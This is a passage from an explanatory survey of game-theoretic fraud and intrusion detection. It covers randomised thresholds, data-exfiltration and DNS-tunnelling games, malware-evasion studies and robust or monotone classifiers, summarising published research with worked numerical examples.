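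The false positive rate rises faster as the defender pushes the attacker's payoff lower. To lower the payoff by one unit, she must raise the probability of detection by 10 percentage points at every level that still earns him more than her target. Between payoffs of 6 and 4, this affects only the high level, and the false positive rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per unit. Between 4 and 2, it rises by 1 point per unit, because 10% of legitimate users are at the medium or high level. Below 2, everyone is affected and it rises by 10 points per unit. The defender can therefore deter behaviour that is rare among legitimate users with few false positives, and most false positives come from deterring attacks that look like ordinary use.

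If the detector used a fixed threshold that always flagged the medium and high levels and never the low one, the attacker would again earn 2, but the false positive rate would be 10% instead of 2.2%. Always flagging the higher levels reduces their payoff to the attacker more than is needed to make the low level equally attractive.

The defender may not want to remove all of the attacker's gain. In the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, she loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a set amount for each false alarm. Suppose 1% of users are attackers and she loses 0.5 per false alarm. Reducing every attacker's gain by one unit saves her 0.01 per user. In the last step of the table, the same reduction would add almost 0.05 per user in false-alarm losses, so she stops at the policy that flags 2.2% of legitimate users and lets the attacker earn 2.

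In the resulting Nash equilibrium, the attacker chooses the low level about half the time and divides the rest between the medium and high levels in a ratio of nine to one, the same as among legitimate users. Dritsoula and colleagues found more generally that when the detector flags a behaviour only some of the time, the attacker uses it in proportion to its frequency among legitimate users. If he used it more than that, the defender would have reason to flag it every time.

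The false positive rate needed for full deterrence also depends on the attacker's costs. Doubling his loss from detection to 20 would halve every flagging probability needed to deter him and lower the false positive rate from 22.2% to 11.1%. If he instead had to spend 2 on requests at every level, his rewards would fall to 0, 2 and 4, and the false positive rate would be only 2.2%. The request cost has a larger effect here because it makes the low level, where most legitimate users are, worthless to him. But honest customers would also have to pay a fee per request.

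Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not fit every crime. A spammer whose message the filter blocks never receives the reward. The researchers also assume that the penalty for being detected is the same whatever the attacker did, whereas a tax evader's fine usually depends on how much he concealed.

### Different kinds of attacker

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, relax both of these assumptions and allow for several types of attacker. A type-*i* attacker gains *U*ᵢᵘ(*v*) if the detector misses him and loses *U*ᵢᵈ(*v*) if it catches him. The defender does not know which type she faces, only how likely each one is. To hold type *i* to a payoff of *G*ᵢ, she must flag *v* with a probability of at least

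(*U*ᵢᵘ(*v*) − *G*ᵢ) / (*U*ᵢᵘ(*v*) + *U*ᵢᵈ(*v*))

The defender calculates this for every type and uses the highest value, or zero if they are all negative. The denominator is the difference between the attacker's payoff if he escapes and his payoff if he is caught. If the attacker in the three-level example forfeited his reward on detection and also lost 10, full deterrence would require a false positive rate of 17.9% instead of 22.2%.

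If the defender takes the highest value, the attackers with the least to lose can determine how strict the detector must be. Suppose some attackers in the original example lose only 6 when detected, perhaps because they buy cheap accounts. To deter them, the detector has to flag the three levels with probabilities of one third, two thirds and one, which raises the false positive rate to 37%. The defender can avoid some of this increase by setting a separate *G*ᵢ for each type. If attackers with cheap accounts are rare, it may be better to let them make a profit than to flag so many more legitimate users.

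This approach reduces the defender's problem to choosing one number per type, however many features the detector uses. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender can learn good values from labelled examples without knowing how legitimate users behave or how common each type is. With enough examples, the method is very likely to find the best strategy exactly. The defender must still know every type's gains and losses for each example.

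They illustrated the method with 284,807 card transactions by European customers in 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replaced the real fraudsters with simulated ones who gain the amount of the transaction if they succeed and nothing if they fail. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of its value. The detector flagged a €700 transaction about 90% of the time when that fraction was 0.6%, and about 10% of the time when it was 7.4%. By the formula above, these probabilities let a fraudster earn an average of about €70 and €630 per attempt, respectively.

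The simulated fraudster loses nothing when he is caught, so he keeps attacking as long as he has any chance of success. With *U*ᵈ = 0 and *G* = 0, the formula gives a probability of one for every transaction, so the bank would have to block them all. Random detection can make such an attacker choose smaller amounts, but he will abstain only if he loses something when caught or if trying has a cost.

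### When the false positive rate has a limit

Many operators cannot estimate the cost of a false alarm but know how many they can handle. They can use the Neyman-Pearson approach, a standard statistical method in which they set a maximum false positive rate and look for the detector that catches the most attacks within that limit.

In *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) study an attacker who can disguise the messages on which such a detector relies. The attacker wants to reduce the detection rate, but incurs a penalty that grows with the difference between the disguised and original messages. Hu, Chen and Zhu measure this difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A parameter *λ* sets how heavy the penalty is for a given difference.

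Against a detector that does not expect manipulation, the attacker's best response is to make the messages that would raise an alarm less frequent by a factor of *e*^(−1/*λ*), relative to the others. If the detection rate was *P* before, it becomes

*P e*^(−1/*λ*) / (*P e*^(−1/*λ*) + 1 − *P*)

A detector that used to catch 90% of attacks would catch 77% at *λ* = 1, 55% at *λ* = 0.5, 14% at *λ* = 0.25, and none if disguise costs nothing. The false positive rate stays the same, so an operator who monitors only that rate would not notice the decline.

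Hu and colleagues also analyse a detector that accounts for possible manipulation when interpreting each message. It catches more attacks than the unsuspecting detector, though fewer than it would if no one disguised anything. Against this detector, the attacker reshapes a middle range of messages so that they fall exactly on the threshold, where raising an alarm and letting them pass are equally good choices for the defender. The comparison between the detectors is not exact, because the unsuspecting detector has a limit on the share of normal users flagged, while the other has a limit on the probability that a particular flagged message came from a normal user.

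In this game the attacker always attacks, so it measures how well he can hide but not whether he would do better to abstain. In the three-level example, a tighter limit on false positives weakens deterrence. With a limit of 1%, the defender can flag the medium level 8% of the time and the high level 28% of the time, which leaves the attacker a payoff of 3.2. At 0.1% he can earn 5, and at 0.01% he can earn 5.9, almost as much as with no detector. For him to abstain under the 1% limit, his loss from detection would have to be 222, or 37 times his largest reward.

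### When the attacker always or never attacks

A defender can randomise between classifiers instead of thresholds. Samsinger and colleagues consider a choice between a standard classifier and a robust one, which withstands more attacks but makes more mistakes on ordinary cases. Attacking is profitable only if the success rate exceeds a break-even value that depends on the reward, the running cost and the penalty for failure.

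An attacker always attacks if his success rate is above break-even even against the robust classifier, and never attacks if it is below break-even even against the standard one. Between these extremes, his decision depends on how often the defender uses each classifier. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time against the standard classifier and 10% against the robust one. An attacker who gains 100 from success, loses 25 from failure and has no running costs breaks even at 20%. The defender can make him indifferent by using each classifier half the time, and any greater use of the robust one will make him abstain. If he lost only 5 from failure, he would break even at about 5% and always attack. If he lost 100, he would need a success rate of 50% and would never attack.

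In the intermediate case, abstention is hard to maintain unless the defender can commit to a strategy. Once attackers stay away, the robust classifier only adds mistakes, so she has reason to switch back to the standard one, and attacking becomes profitable again. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise and some attacks continue. A defender who publicly commits to using the robust classifier often enough can keep attackers away, as long as they believe she will keep using it after the attacks stop.

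Deterrence may also do the defender more harm than good. Samsinger and colleagues show this with published results for an image classifier. Training it to resist attacks lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the robust version made fewer mistakes overall only if attackers had altered at least 17% of the images. They suggest that in practice the share an attacker can influence may be as low as 1%. A defender who cares equally about all mistakes would then keep the standard classifier, even though the attacker always attacks. The conclusion would change if a missed attack did much more harm than an ordinary error, as it often does in security.

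In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) extended this game to any number of classifiers and attacks, and distinguished attackers by how much they know about the system. The researchers measured accuracy, robustness and computing costs for three classifier designs, two training methods and four attacks in several variants. They used the 300 resulting data points to work out what each side would do under a wide range of conditions.

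When attackers had to pay for computation, some cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant became rational choices. One is a universal perturbation, a single alteration that an attacker can reuse on many inputs. A defender who prepares only for the strongest attack may therefore be preparing for one that few attackers would pay for. Merkle and colleagues also found that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about her system. Random thresholds depend less on secrecy because they can still deter an attacker who knows everything about the system except the current threshold.

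### When the defender does not know the attacker's payoffs

A serious objection to all of these models is that the defender must know what an attack is worth to the attacker and what he loses if caught, and criminals do not disclose either figure. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that both sides know all the payoffs, and even Roussillon and Loiseau assume that the defender knows them for each type.

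Deterrence can fail if the defender overestimates the attacker's loss from detection. In the three-level example, suppose the defender believes the attacker loses 10 when detected, and sets the detection probabilities to 20%, 40% and 60%. If the attacker loses only 6, he can expect to earn 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 at the three levels, so he will choose the high level despite the 60% chance of being caught. The defender still flags 22.2% of her legitimate users.

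The defender could protect herself by assuming the lowest plausible loss, but planning for a loss of 6 would increase false positives from 22.2% to 37%. If she thought the loss might be close to zero, no detector could make the attacker abstain.

Adversarial risk analysis, an approach from Bayesian decision theory, offers a less extreme response. The defender puts a probability distribution on the attacker's payoffs, draws many possible attackers from it, and works out what each would do against a given detector. From the results, she estimates how likely each attack is and how likely the attacker is to abstain. She repeats this for other detectors and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. Unlike the equilibrium calculations, this method does not require the two sides to know each other's payoffs.

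Suppose the service has 99,000 legitimate users and 1,000 attackers, and the defender thinks that a tenth of the attackers lose 6 on detection and the others lose 10. The detector designed for a loss of 10 deters 900 attackers and raises about 22,000 false alarms. The stricter detector deters all 1,000 but raises about 36,600. That is almost 150 more false alarms for each additional attacker deterred, which makes sense only if attacks are very harmful compared with false alarms.

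The result depends on how accurate the defender's estimates are. Records of past attacks and market prices for stolen accounts can help her make them, but she also has to guess what the attacker believes about her detector. If he underestimates his chance of getting caught, he may attack when the calculation predicts he will abstain.

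## Detectors trained on attackers who hide among harmless requests

The games described so far involve short lists of behaviours or thresholds, so the defender can find the attacker's best response by checking every option. A customer's query history can vary in too many ways to check them all. The defender can instead write a program that simulates the attacker and searches for good disguises, then train the detector on the disguises it finds. The detector's performance against real criminals depends largely on how good that search is, because the training data won't include any disguises the search misses.

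### Simulating the attacker

Michal Najman took this approach in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Detecting Malicious Behavior in Network Security*, his 2019 master's thesis on attacks against a URL reputation service. He compared the resulting detector with an anomaly detector, which learns what legitimate activity looks like and flags anything different. It needs no examples of attacks, which helps a service that has many query histories from legitimate users but few from confirmed criminals. But unusual activity is often harmless, so an anomaly detector may use up many of the false positives it is allowed on hospitals whose staff browse at night or researchers who look up obscure sites, even if a criminal would gain nothing by behaving like them.

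Najman started from empirical risk minimisation, the standard principle of choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training examples. This principle assumes that the examples stay the same whichever classifier the defender chooses. An adaptive attacker violates this assumption because his best disguise depends on the detector. Najman therefore derived a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation contains another. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the cover activity that best hides his primary activity from a given detector. In the outer problem, the defender looks for the detector with the lowest loss, knowing that the attacker will respond this way. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

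Finding the attacker's best response from scratch for every possible detector would take too long, so these training programs usually alternate between adjusting the simulated attacker's cover activity to the current detector and adjusting the detector to the new attacks. The program also has to limit false positives, because otherwise it could catch every attacker by flagging everyone. Najman's algorithm approximates a locally optimal detector, meaning that no small adjustment would improve it, although a very different detector might be better.

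The simulated attacker uses the gradient of the detector's score to decide which harmless queries to add. If one more query about a news site would lower the score by 0.02 and one more about an online shop would lower it by 0.01, he should start with news sites. Najman combined two standard methods, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The first changes every feature by the same small amount, in whichever direction lowers the score. The second takes many small steps and, after each one, moves the result back to the nearest point that meets the attacker's constraints. The obvious constraint here is that the attacker can add queries but can't remove the ones he needs.

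Disguise is easier under this constraint than it is for malware, because extra queries leave the primary activity intact. A criminal is therefore more likely to be able to achieve the numbers that the attack program generates, although he still has to turn them into whole queries about existing addresses.

The optimal detector in Najman's model is stochastic, meaning it flags a history with some probability instead of always or never. A fixed boundary, like a known threshold, would let the attacker add just enough harmless requests to avoid detection. Probabilities also suit gradient-based training because they change gradually as training adjusts the detector, while a yes-or-no verdict stays the same until it flips and so provides no useful gradient.

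### The comparison with anomaly detection

Najman tested both detectors on the Trend Micro data and on attacks from his own algorithm. The detector trained on simulated attackers did better than the anomaly detector at all three false positive rates, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. It also detected attacks it had not been trained on. The lowest rate is the most relevant to a large service but the hardest to measure, because a test on 100,000 honest histories produces only ten false alarms on average, so chance has a large effect on the result.

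The thesis abstract reports which detector was better but not by how much, and whether an attack is profitable depends on the size of that difference. Suppose one detector catches 10% of attackers and another catches 20%. An attacker who earns 100 if he escapes and loses 300 if caught would expect to gain 60 against the first and 20 against the second, before subtracting the cost of his requests. He would therefore still attack against the better detector if his requests cost less than 20.

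The test also favoured the trained detector. The attacks it had not seen came from the same algorithm as those it had trained on, while the anomaly detector had learned only from legitimate data. The result is good evidence that training on an attack method helps against that method, but weaker evidence that it helps against criminals who look for disguises in some other way.

Najman's attacker is stronger than a real customer in one way: it has the inside knowledge of the detector needed to compute a gradient. But gradient methods improve a disguise in small steps, and can get stuck at one that no small change improves. A criminal might instead copy a real company's query history and add his own addresses, or divide ten addresses among ten accounts. Against these attacks, the trained detector could lose its advantage. A convincing test would run a separate attack program, with a different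 search method, against both detectors.

Treating a company's customer records as legitimate carries a further risk. If some customers are undiscovered criminals, both detectors learn to classify their behavior as normal, and would then be worst at catching the attackers who were already good at hiding.

### Remembering earlier attacks

Alternating between attacker and defender can also produce a repeating cycle. Suppose a criminal can hide among queries about either news sites or shops. Detector A catches 90% of attackers who hide among news sites and 20% of those who hide among shops, and detector B does the reverse. If the program always trains on the latest attack, it produces A, the attacker switches to shops, it produces B, and the attacker switches back to news sites. Whichever detector the defender finally deploys, the attacker can choose the disguise it catches only 20% of the time.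 If the defender instead picks A or B at random with equal probability, she catches 55% of attackers whichever disguise they choose.

The double oracle algorithm avoids such circles by keeping earlier strategies. It starts with a few attacks and a few detectors, finds the best way for each side to mix them, and adds each side's best response to the other's mixture. It repeats these steps until it finds no better response for either side. *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions* (Šilhavý, 2019), another master's thesis from the Czech Technical University, applies the algorithm to classification with a strict limit on false positives. The algorithm still needs a good search for attacks, because it will stop too early if the search misses the attacker's best response.

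### Stealing data a little at a time

Data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a network, presents a similar problem. An attacker may upload stolen files to a service such as Google Drive that employees also use for ordinary work. Uploading more at once gains him more if he goes undetected, but it also makes his traffic stand out more.

*Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2017) models data exfiltration as a game played over many time windows. The defender chooses a threshold, possibly at random, for each group of similar users. In each window, the attacker chooses how much data to upload. If the computer's total traffic stays within the threshold, he keeps the data and can upload more in the next window. If it exceeds the threshold, he gains nothing in that window and the attack ends.

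The model discounts each later window by a factor *γ*, because the data may lose its value or the computer may go offline. If the attacker uploads the same amount each time and stays below the threshold with probability *P*, his expected total is

*aP* / (1 − *γP*)

The study uses *γ* = 0.9. Suppose an upload of 1 MB escapes detection 95% of the time, 2 MB 90% of the time, and 4 MB 70% of the time. The expected totals are 6.6, 9.5 and 7.6 MB, so the attacker does best with 2 MB. Uploading 4 MB would bring in more in the first window, but he would probably lose the later ones. The penalty for detection here is the data he can no longer steal.

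Durkota and colleagues used 12 weeks of uploads by 5,864 Google Drive users, divided into six-hour windows, and sorted the users into seven groups. They considered two kinds of attacker. An insider is an employee who knows which group his computer belongs to, while an outsider has taken over a computer and must infer its group from its traffic. Either may add his uploads to the user's normal traffic or replace that traffic. The researchers limited the false positive rate to 1%, which could still mean about 235 false alarms a day across all the users.

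The table shows how much data, in discounted megabytes, the attacker can expect to steal. The researchers could calculate only a range for the outsider.

| Detector | Insider, replacing traffic | Insider, adding traffic | Outsider, replacing traffic | Outsider, adding traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal random thresholds | 23.7 | 3.6 | 18.7–24.8 | 3.1–3.4 |
| Optimal fixed thresholds | 33.6 | 5.0 | 24.2–29.9 | 3.8–4.5 |
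| Each group's threshold set to give 1% false positives | 65.3 | 12.3 | 54.9–57.6 | 10.4–10.8 |
| Same threshold for everyone | 68.9 | 14.5 | 65.5–68.9 | 14.0–14.6 |

Setting every group's threshold to give the same false positive rate allows very large uploads from the busiest users, while a single threshold for everyone is far too high for people who rarely upload anything. The optimal detector accepts a higher false positive rate in some groups than in others, depending on how much an attacker could take. Most of the improvement comes from varying the false positive rate in this way, and randomising the thresholds cuts the insider's total by a further 29%.

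An attacker who can't switch off the normal traffic has to leave room for it under the threshold, so the insider steals less than a sixth as much when he adds to that traffic as when he replaces it. In this game, legitimate activity the attacker doesn't control works against him, unlike cover activity he chooses himself.

The outsider starts cautiously. When he adds to normal traffic, he uploads about 1 MB in the first window and more later, as he learns what kind of computer he has. The defender can exploit this caution by setting low thresholds for the two quietest groups, which make up 31% of users. She is then almost certain to catch him on his first upload from one of their computers, before he has learned much. To stay within the limit on false positives, she has to set higher thresholds for some of the busier groups.

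### Whether the simulated thief is strong enough

Durkota and colleagues calculated the insider's best upload exactly from a list of possible sizes and bounded what any strategy could achieve for the outsider, rather than relying on gradient steps to find attacks. A better search would therefore change little within the rules of the game.

The model has the insider upload the same amount in every window, even though each window he survives is evidence that his threshold is high. If he adds to normal traffic, he might steal more by raising his uploads as this evidence accumulates. The results support this, since an outsider who can adapt steals between 3.6 and 4.8 MB against the detector designed for the insider, at least as much as the insider does, despite knowing less. Even so, the insider's total would have to more than triple to reach the 12 MB that the simple rule allows.

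A mistake about the type of attacker does more damage. If the defender prepares for an insider who replaces traffic but faces an outsider who adds to it, the outsider could steal up to 8.3 MB instead of 3.4 MB. Planning for the attacker who can steal the most is therefore not always safe, because the thresholds that best limit that attacker can be wrong for a more constrained one.

No attacker in this game would abstain, because he loses only future gains if caught, and nothing is deducted from his reward for uploading. The value of a stolen megabyte also varies. A 3.6 MB limit would make stealing an unreleased film impractical, but 3.6 MB of plain text could hold about 200,000 card numbers. A defender would have to measure the reward in money instead of megabytes to know which thefts were still worth attempting.

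### When the defender sees only the total

The 2017 model uses a single feature, the volume of uploads. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, extended the approach to several features. The attacker receives a reward *R*(*f*) for an action *f* if he escapes detection, and nothing otherwise. If *ρ*(*f*) is the probability of detection, his expected payoff is

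(1 − *ρ*(*f*))*R*(*f*)

The defender looks for the detector that makes the attacker's best payoff as small as possible while keeping false positives within a limit.

If the defender could observe the attacker's action directly, she could apply the earlier formula for the smallest flagging probability that holds him to a payoff of *V*, which here becomes 1 − *V*/*R*(*f*). A program can find the lowest *V* that keeps false positives within the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. In the earlier three-level example, with rewards of 2, 4 and 6, suppose that a detected attacker loses only his reward. With a false positive limit of 5%, the program first tries *V* = 3, which would flag 2.75% of legitimate users. That leaves room for a stricter detector, so it next tries 1.5, which would flag almost 29%. It continues until it reaches about 2.07.

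In practice, the defender sees the attacker's activity and the user's combined. Petrova and colleagues give the example of someone stealing a file through a Dropbox folder that the computer's owner also uses. The monitoring system records one hourly total, so the defender can't tell how much of it the attacker sent or what that part was worth to him.

One way to handle this is to divide each feature into intervals and solve the resulting game exactly, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as features are added. With three features, the researchers were limited to 12 intervals per feature, and with five features, to four. With ten features, they could not solve the game within a day.

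Their alternative builds on an algorithm called exploitability descent and trains a neural network as the detector. Exploitability is the payoff that the best attacker can get against a detector, and training is meant to lower it. In each round, the program searches for the best attack on the current network, then adjusts the network to flag that attack more often. A penalty for false positives grows while their rate is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. The conference version, by Petrova, Najman and colleagues, cites Najman's thesis as one of two sources for this algorithm.

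The program saves the networks from all rounds, then combines two of them. Suppose one has a false positive rate of 3% and allows the attacker a payoff of 70, while another has a rate of 8% and allows 50. Using the first 60% of the time and the second 40% gives a false positive rate of 5%. The attacker can then expect at most 62, the weighted average of the two payoffs. He may get less, because he has to choose one attack without knowing which network will be used.

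The search for attacks takes most of the computing time, more than 93% with three features, so it is tempting to search less. During training, the program tried 256 random actions per feature and improved each one in small steps. In tests on artificial data, it tried 2,000 random actions per feature without improving them. With three features, those 6,000 tries cover the possibilities about as well as a grid with 18 values for each feature. With 20 features, 40,000 tries correspond to fewer than two values for each. Petrova and colleagues report that in a simplified game with 20 features, the attacker earned on average only 6.5% more against the trained detector than against a near-optimal one. Such a sparse search could easily have missed better attacks, so the real gap may be larger.

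### The claim of 50% more throughput

Petrova and colleagues also tested their detector on 20,000 real DNS queries. DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, can carry stolen data if an attacker encodes pieces of it in the names he looks up. They grouped queries made to the same domain within 20 seconds and measured each group's total length, total entropy (a measure of how random the text looks) and number of special symbols. They compared their detector with four standard anomaly detectors, with the false positive rate limited to 5%.

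They concluded that an attacker could achieve 50% higher throughput against the best standard detector than against theirs. The table gives the results of the attacker's best attack on each detector. The chance of detection follows from the other two columns.

| Detector | Reward if undetected | Chance of detection | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against an attacker | 146.7 | 60% | 58.8 |
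| Principal component analysis | 167.2 | 49% | 85.8 |
| Isolation forest | 217.9 | 60% | 86.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 188.2 | 54% | 87.4 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 231.6 | 43% | 131.0 |

The difference between 58.8 and 85.8 is 46%, which the researchers rounded up. It is a difference in reward, which they approximated by multiplying total length by total entropy, rather than in data per second. An attacker who sends twice as many similar queries doubles both totals and so quadruples this reward, but moves only twice as much data. If the reward were the square root of the product, the same two attacks would differ by about 37%, and the attacker might prefer different ones.

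The ranking looks fairly secure within this experiment. For each detector, the researchers took the best of 30,000 random attacks, which is a dense search when there are only three features. When they repeated the search 10,000 times, the estimates ranged only from 58.37 to 58.75. The search is therefore consistent, but it could miss a small gap in the detector every time. To reverse the ranking, a better attacker would have to find an attack worth 46% more against the trained detector without improving comparably against the others. A stronger test would have refined the best random attacks step by step, as the training program does.

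The practical value of the result is less certain. For a domain that a network contacts continuously, a 5% false positive rate on 20-second windows produces 216 false alarms a day. The comparison also does not separate the benefit of flagging at random from the benefit of knowing the attacker's goals.

The game covers only one window, so the attacker has no reason to protect what he could gain in later ones. He chooses an attack that the trained detector catches 60% of the time. If the risk were the same in every window, he would have about a 1% chance of going undetected for five windows, or 100 seconds. An attacker stealing a large database would choose an attack that is harder to detect, and the detectors might rank differently against such patient attackers.

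As in the 2017 study, the attacker never gains by abstaining, because his worst outcome is earning nothing. A large enough penalty for detection would change this. As a rough estimate from the table, an extra loss of about 98 on detection would cancel the profit from his best attack on the trained detector, compared with about 176 for principal component analysis. He might still profit from a smaller attack, so deterring him completely could require a larger loss.

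### Working with an existing classifier

A company that already has a fraud detector may not want to replace it with one trained in this way. Samusevich addressed this situation in *Game Theoretic Optimization of Detecting Malicious Behavior*, a master's thesis written with the security division of the telecommunications company O2 Czech Republic. His method treats the classifier as a black box, so it works with any learning algorithm. The method limits the false alarm rate, estimates the gains of different types of attacker from collected data, and allows for attackers who do not always make the best choice.

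In tests on the company's fraud data, the method preserved the classifier's accuracy on new cases when fraudsters did not adapt, and made it more robust when they behaved as modelled. The test is limited because the same assumptions shaped both the defence and the simulated fraudsters. An attacker with other goals, or better knowledge of the detector, might do more damage. Estimating gains from data is still an advantage over the exfiltration studies, which used a reward formula fixed in advance.

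Petrova and colleagues consider a related black-box approach suboptimal because the defender trains the classifier without considering attackers and later optimises only its thresholds. If the classifier gives a well-disguised fraudster and an honest customer the same score, no rule based on that score can tell them apart. Retraining might find a feature that does. However, the black-box approach is easier to adopt, and a company can go back to its old system if the model of the attacker turns out to be wrong.

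### Two-level training in 2026

Researchers have since applied two-level training to malware. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) used the automated attack framework MAB-malware against detectors for three malware families, Mokes, Strab and DCRat. Up to 90% of samples evaded standard classifiers and classifiers given basic retraining on evasive samples. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the evasion rate fell to between 0% and 1.89%, and the average number of detector queries needed for a successful evasion rose up to 100-fold.

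For an attacker with many interchangeable samples, this average understates the increase in cost, because he also pays for failed attempts. At an evasion rate of 1.89%, he must try about 53 samples for each success, compared with about 1.1 at 90%. Whether this deters him depends on what a query costs, which may be almost nothing if he has a private copy of the detector.

The result, which the paper describes as near-total immunity, rests on a single attack framework and three families. Scano and colleagues' attack on Android detectors, described earlier, shows how much results can depend on the quality of the attack program. A different program might make changes that MAB-malware doesn't, so the low evasion rates are best read as resistance to this kind of attack.

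Tan (2026), in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, argues that training on simulated attacks improves robustness only near the attacks in the training data. His system, Gamer, is designed to counter fraudsters who falsify transaction features in ways the training data do not cover. It uses a game between fraudster and defender, based on the costs and profits of both, to choose which features the detector should rely on. A feature that separates honest from fraudulent transactions well in old data may be a poor choice if a fraudster can falsify it cheaply.

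## Why some malicious behaviour costs more to disguise

The cost of falsifying a feature varies widely. A spammer can add a hashtag to a tweet for free, but he may have to rent more servers to hide that his pages share a few of them. A disguise tends to be expensive when the attack depends on the feature that gives it away, or when the attacker can increase a feature but not reduce it. It also tends to be expensive when his behaviour is so unusual that he needs a lot of cover, or when the detector observes him for a long time. Defenders can exploit all four conditions, but doing so usually makes their detectors less accurate.

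### Features the attack depends on

A malicious PDF that attacks through a script must contain the script and something to trigger it. Tong and colleagues searched automatically for conserved features of this kind and found very few. The detector SL2013 had 8 among its 6,087 features, its successor Hidost had 7 among 961, and a simplified version of PDFRate had 4 among 135.

The usual statistical methods for selecting features don't reliably find conserved ones. When a model was limited to eight of SL2013's features, only three of the eight it kept were conserved. Many features separate malicious files from benign ones in old data only because attackers were lazy. For example, whether a PDF names an author may be informative today, but an attacker can easily change that. Conserved features may also be common in benign files, which makes them weak evidence on their own.

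Tong and colleagues measured this weakness with a detector that used only the eight conserved features of SL2013. They attacked it with EvadeML, which makes random changes to a PDF and runs each variant in an isolated environment to check that it still does harm. EvadeML had evaded the original SL2013 with 84 of 100 test files, but it evaded the new detector with none. On ordinary files, however, the new detector missed 11% of malware at a false positive rate of 4%, which is far too high for most operators.

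A cruder rule that flagged any PDF containing JavaScript had the same false positive rate but missed the 14% of malware that attacked in some other way. A feature is therefore conserved only for a particular method of attack. An attacker can avoid JavaScript by finding or buying an exploit that doesn't need it, which adds to the cost of the disguise.

Conserved features proved more useful as a constraint during training. When a defender trains a detector on simulated attacks that edit feature values directly, a simulated attack may evade the detector only by deleting the script, which leaves the file harmless. Tong and colleagues prevented this by forbidding changes to the conserved features. The table shows the share of the 100 test files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

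| Attacks used in training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated, any feature may change | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated, conserved features may not change | 87% | 100% |
| EvadeML itself | 96% | 98% |

The constraint cost little accuracy overall, although the detectors caught somewhat less ordinary malware at very low false positive rates.

The detectors trained on EvadeML performed best or nearly best against EvadeML, but often failed against other attacks. In most tests, MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, evaded them every time, but it never evaded the detectors trained with the constraint.

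Tong and colleagues also attacked PDFRate's conserved features. Their attack exploited a bug in the feature extractor so that the detector missed elements that were still in the file. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of these files, while one that used the full set of features and was trained with the constraint caught 98%. A defender therefore has to consider whether an attacker can hide a conserved feature from the extractor, as well as whether he can remove it.

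Even a result of 100% depends on how much effort the attacker made. EvadeML ran for at most 20 generations of 48 variants, or roughly a thousand attempts per file. An attacker with more computing time might succeed where it failed, although running it longer made little difference against the version of SL2013 trained on EvadeML.

These experiments date from 2017 and cover only PDF files. The 2026 attack by Scano and colleagues, described earlier, evaded Android malware detectors based on four kinds of features while preserving the malware's behaviour. This suggests that those detectors relied heavily on features that were not conserved.

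### Adding is easier than removing

As the earlier examples of malware and URL queries suggest, an attacker can usually add to his activity more easily than he can take anything away. A monotone classifier takes advantage of this asymmetry. Write *x* ≤ *x*′ if every feature is at least as large in *x*′ as in *x*. The classifier's malicious score *f* then satisfies

*f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′) whenever *x* ≤ *x*′

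Adding content can never lower the detector's score, so cover activity is useless. To evade detection, the attacker has to remove or reduce something, which may mean giving up part of the attack.

This only works with features that don't fall as the attacker adds cover. In the URL service example, the chance of detection depended on the share of primary requests, which does fall. A monotone detector would have to use counts instead, such as the number of queries about obscure addresses. Suppose a criminal sends ten such queries and nothing else, while an honest security company sends ten among 100,000 ordinary ones. The company's counts are at least as high as the criminal's on every feature, so its score must be at least as high, and the detector can't flag the criminal without also flagging the company. Monotone classifiers lose accuracy because harmless activity can no longer lower a score.

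In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) report that the monotone requirement lowered the detection rate over time by 13% in earlier work by Incer and colleagues on more than 1.1 million program files. The resulting classifier detected only 62% of malware. The loss was smaller when Chen and Wang's group trained several monotone classifiers on a much smaller collection of PDFs. These had an average accuracy of about 99% and a false positive rate below 2%, compared with 99.9% and 0.07% for an ordinary neural network on the same data.

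A defender can reduce the loss by asking for a weaker guarantee. Chen and colleagues treated a PDF as a tree with up to 42 main branches, such as its pages and its descriptive data. They trained neural networks to keep classifying a malicious PDF as malicious whatever an attacker inserted into or deleted from a limited number of branches. The pages branch alone has 1,195 features, each present or absent, which gives 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations. The training method calculates bounds on the network's output over all permitted changes, rather than trying each one, and adjusts the network so that even the worst case is classified as malicious.

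The table shows how the false positive rate depends on the changes a network was trained to withstand. The last column is calculated for a million benign files.

| Changes covered by training | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 700 |
| Insertions or deletions in any one branch | 0.56% | 5,600 |
| Deletions in any two branches | 1.04% | 10,400 |
| Insertions in all 42 branches | 1.93% | 19,300 |
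| Insertions in up to 41 branches | 2.30% | 23,000 |

A network that withstands insertions in all 42 branches also withstands them in 41, so the higher rate in the last row presumably comes from the training procedure, not the guarantee. Training also does not secure the guarantee for every file. For the network in the second row, the guarantee held for an average of 92% of malicious test files across three kinds of change.

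Limiting the permitted changes matters because heavily disguised malware looks much like a benign file, so a network that learns to flag it tends to flag benign files too. Chen and colleagues report that earlier attempts to train detectors on evasive examples raised the false positive rate to as much as 85% for PDFs and 67% for Android apps.

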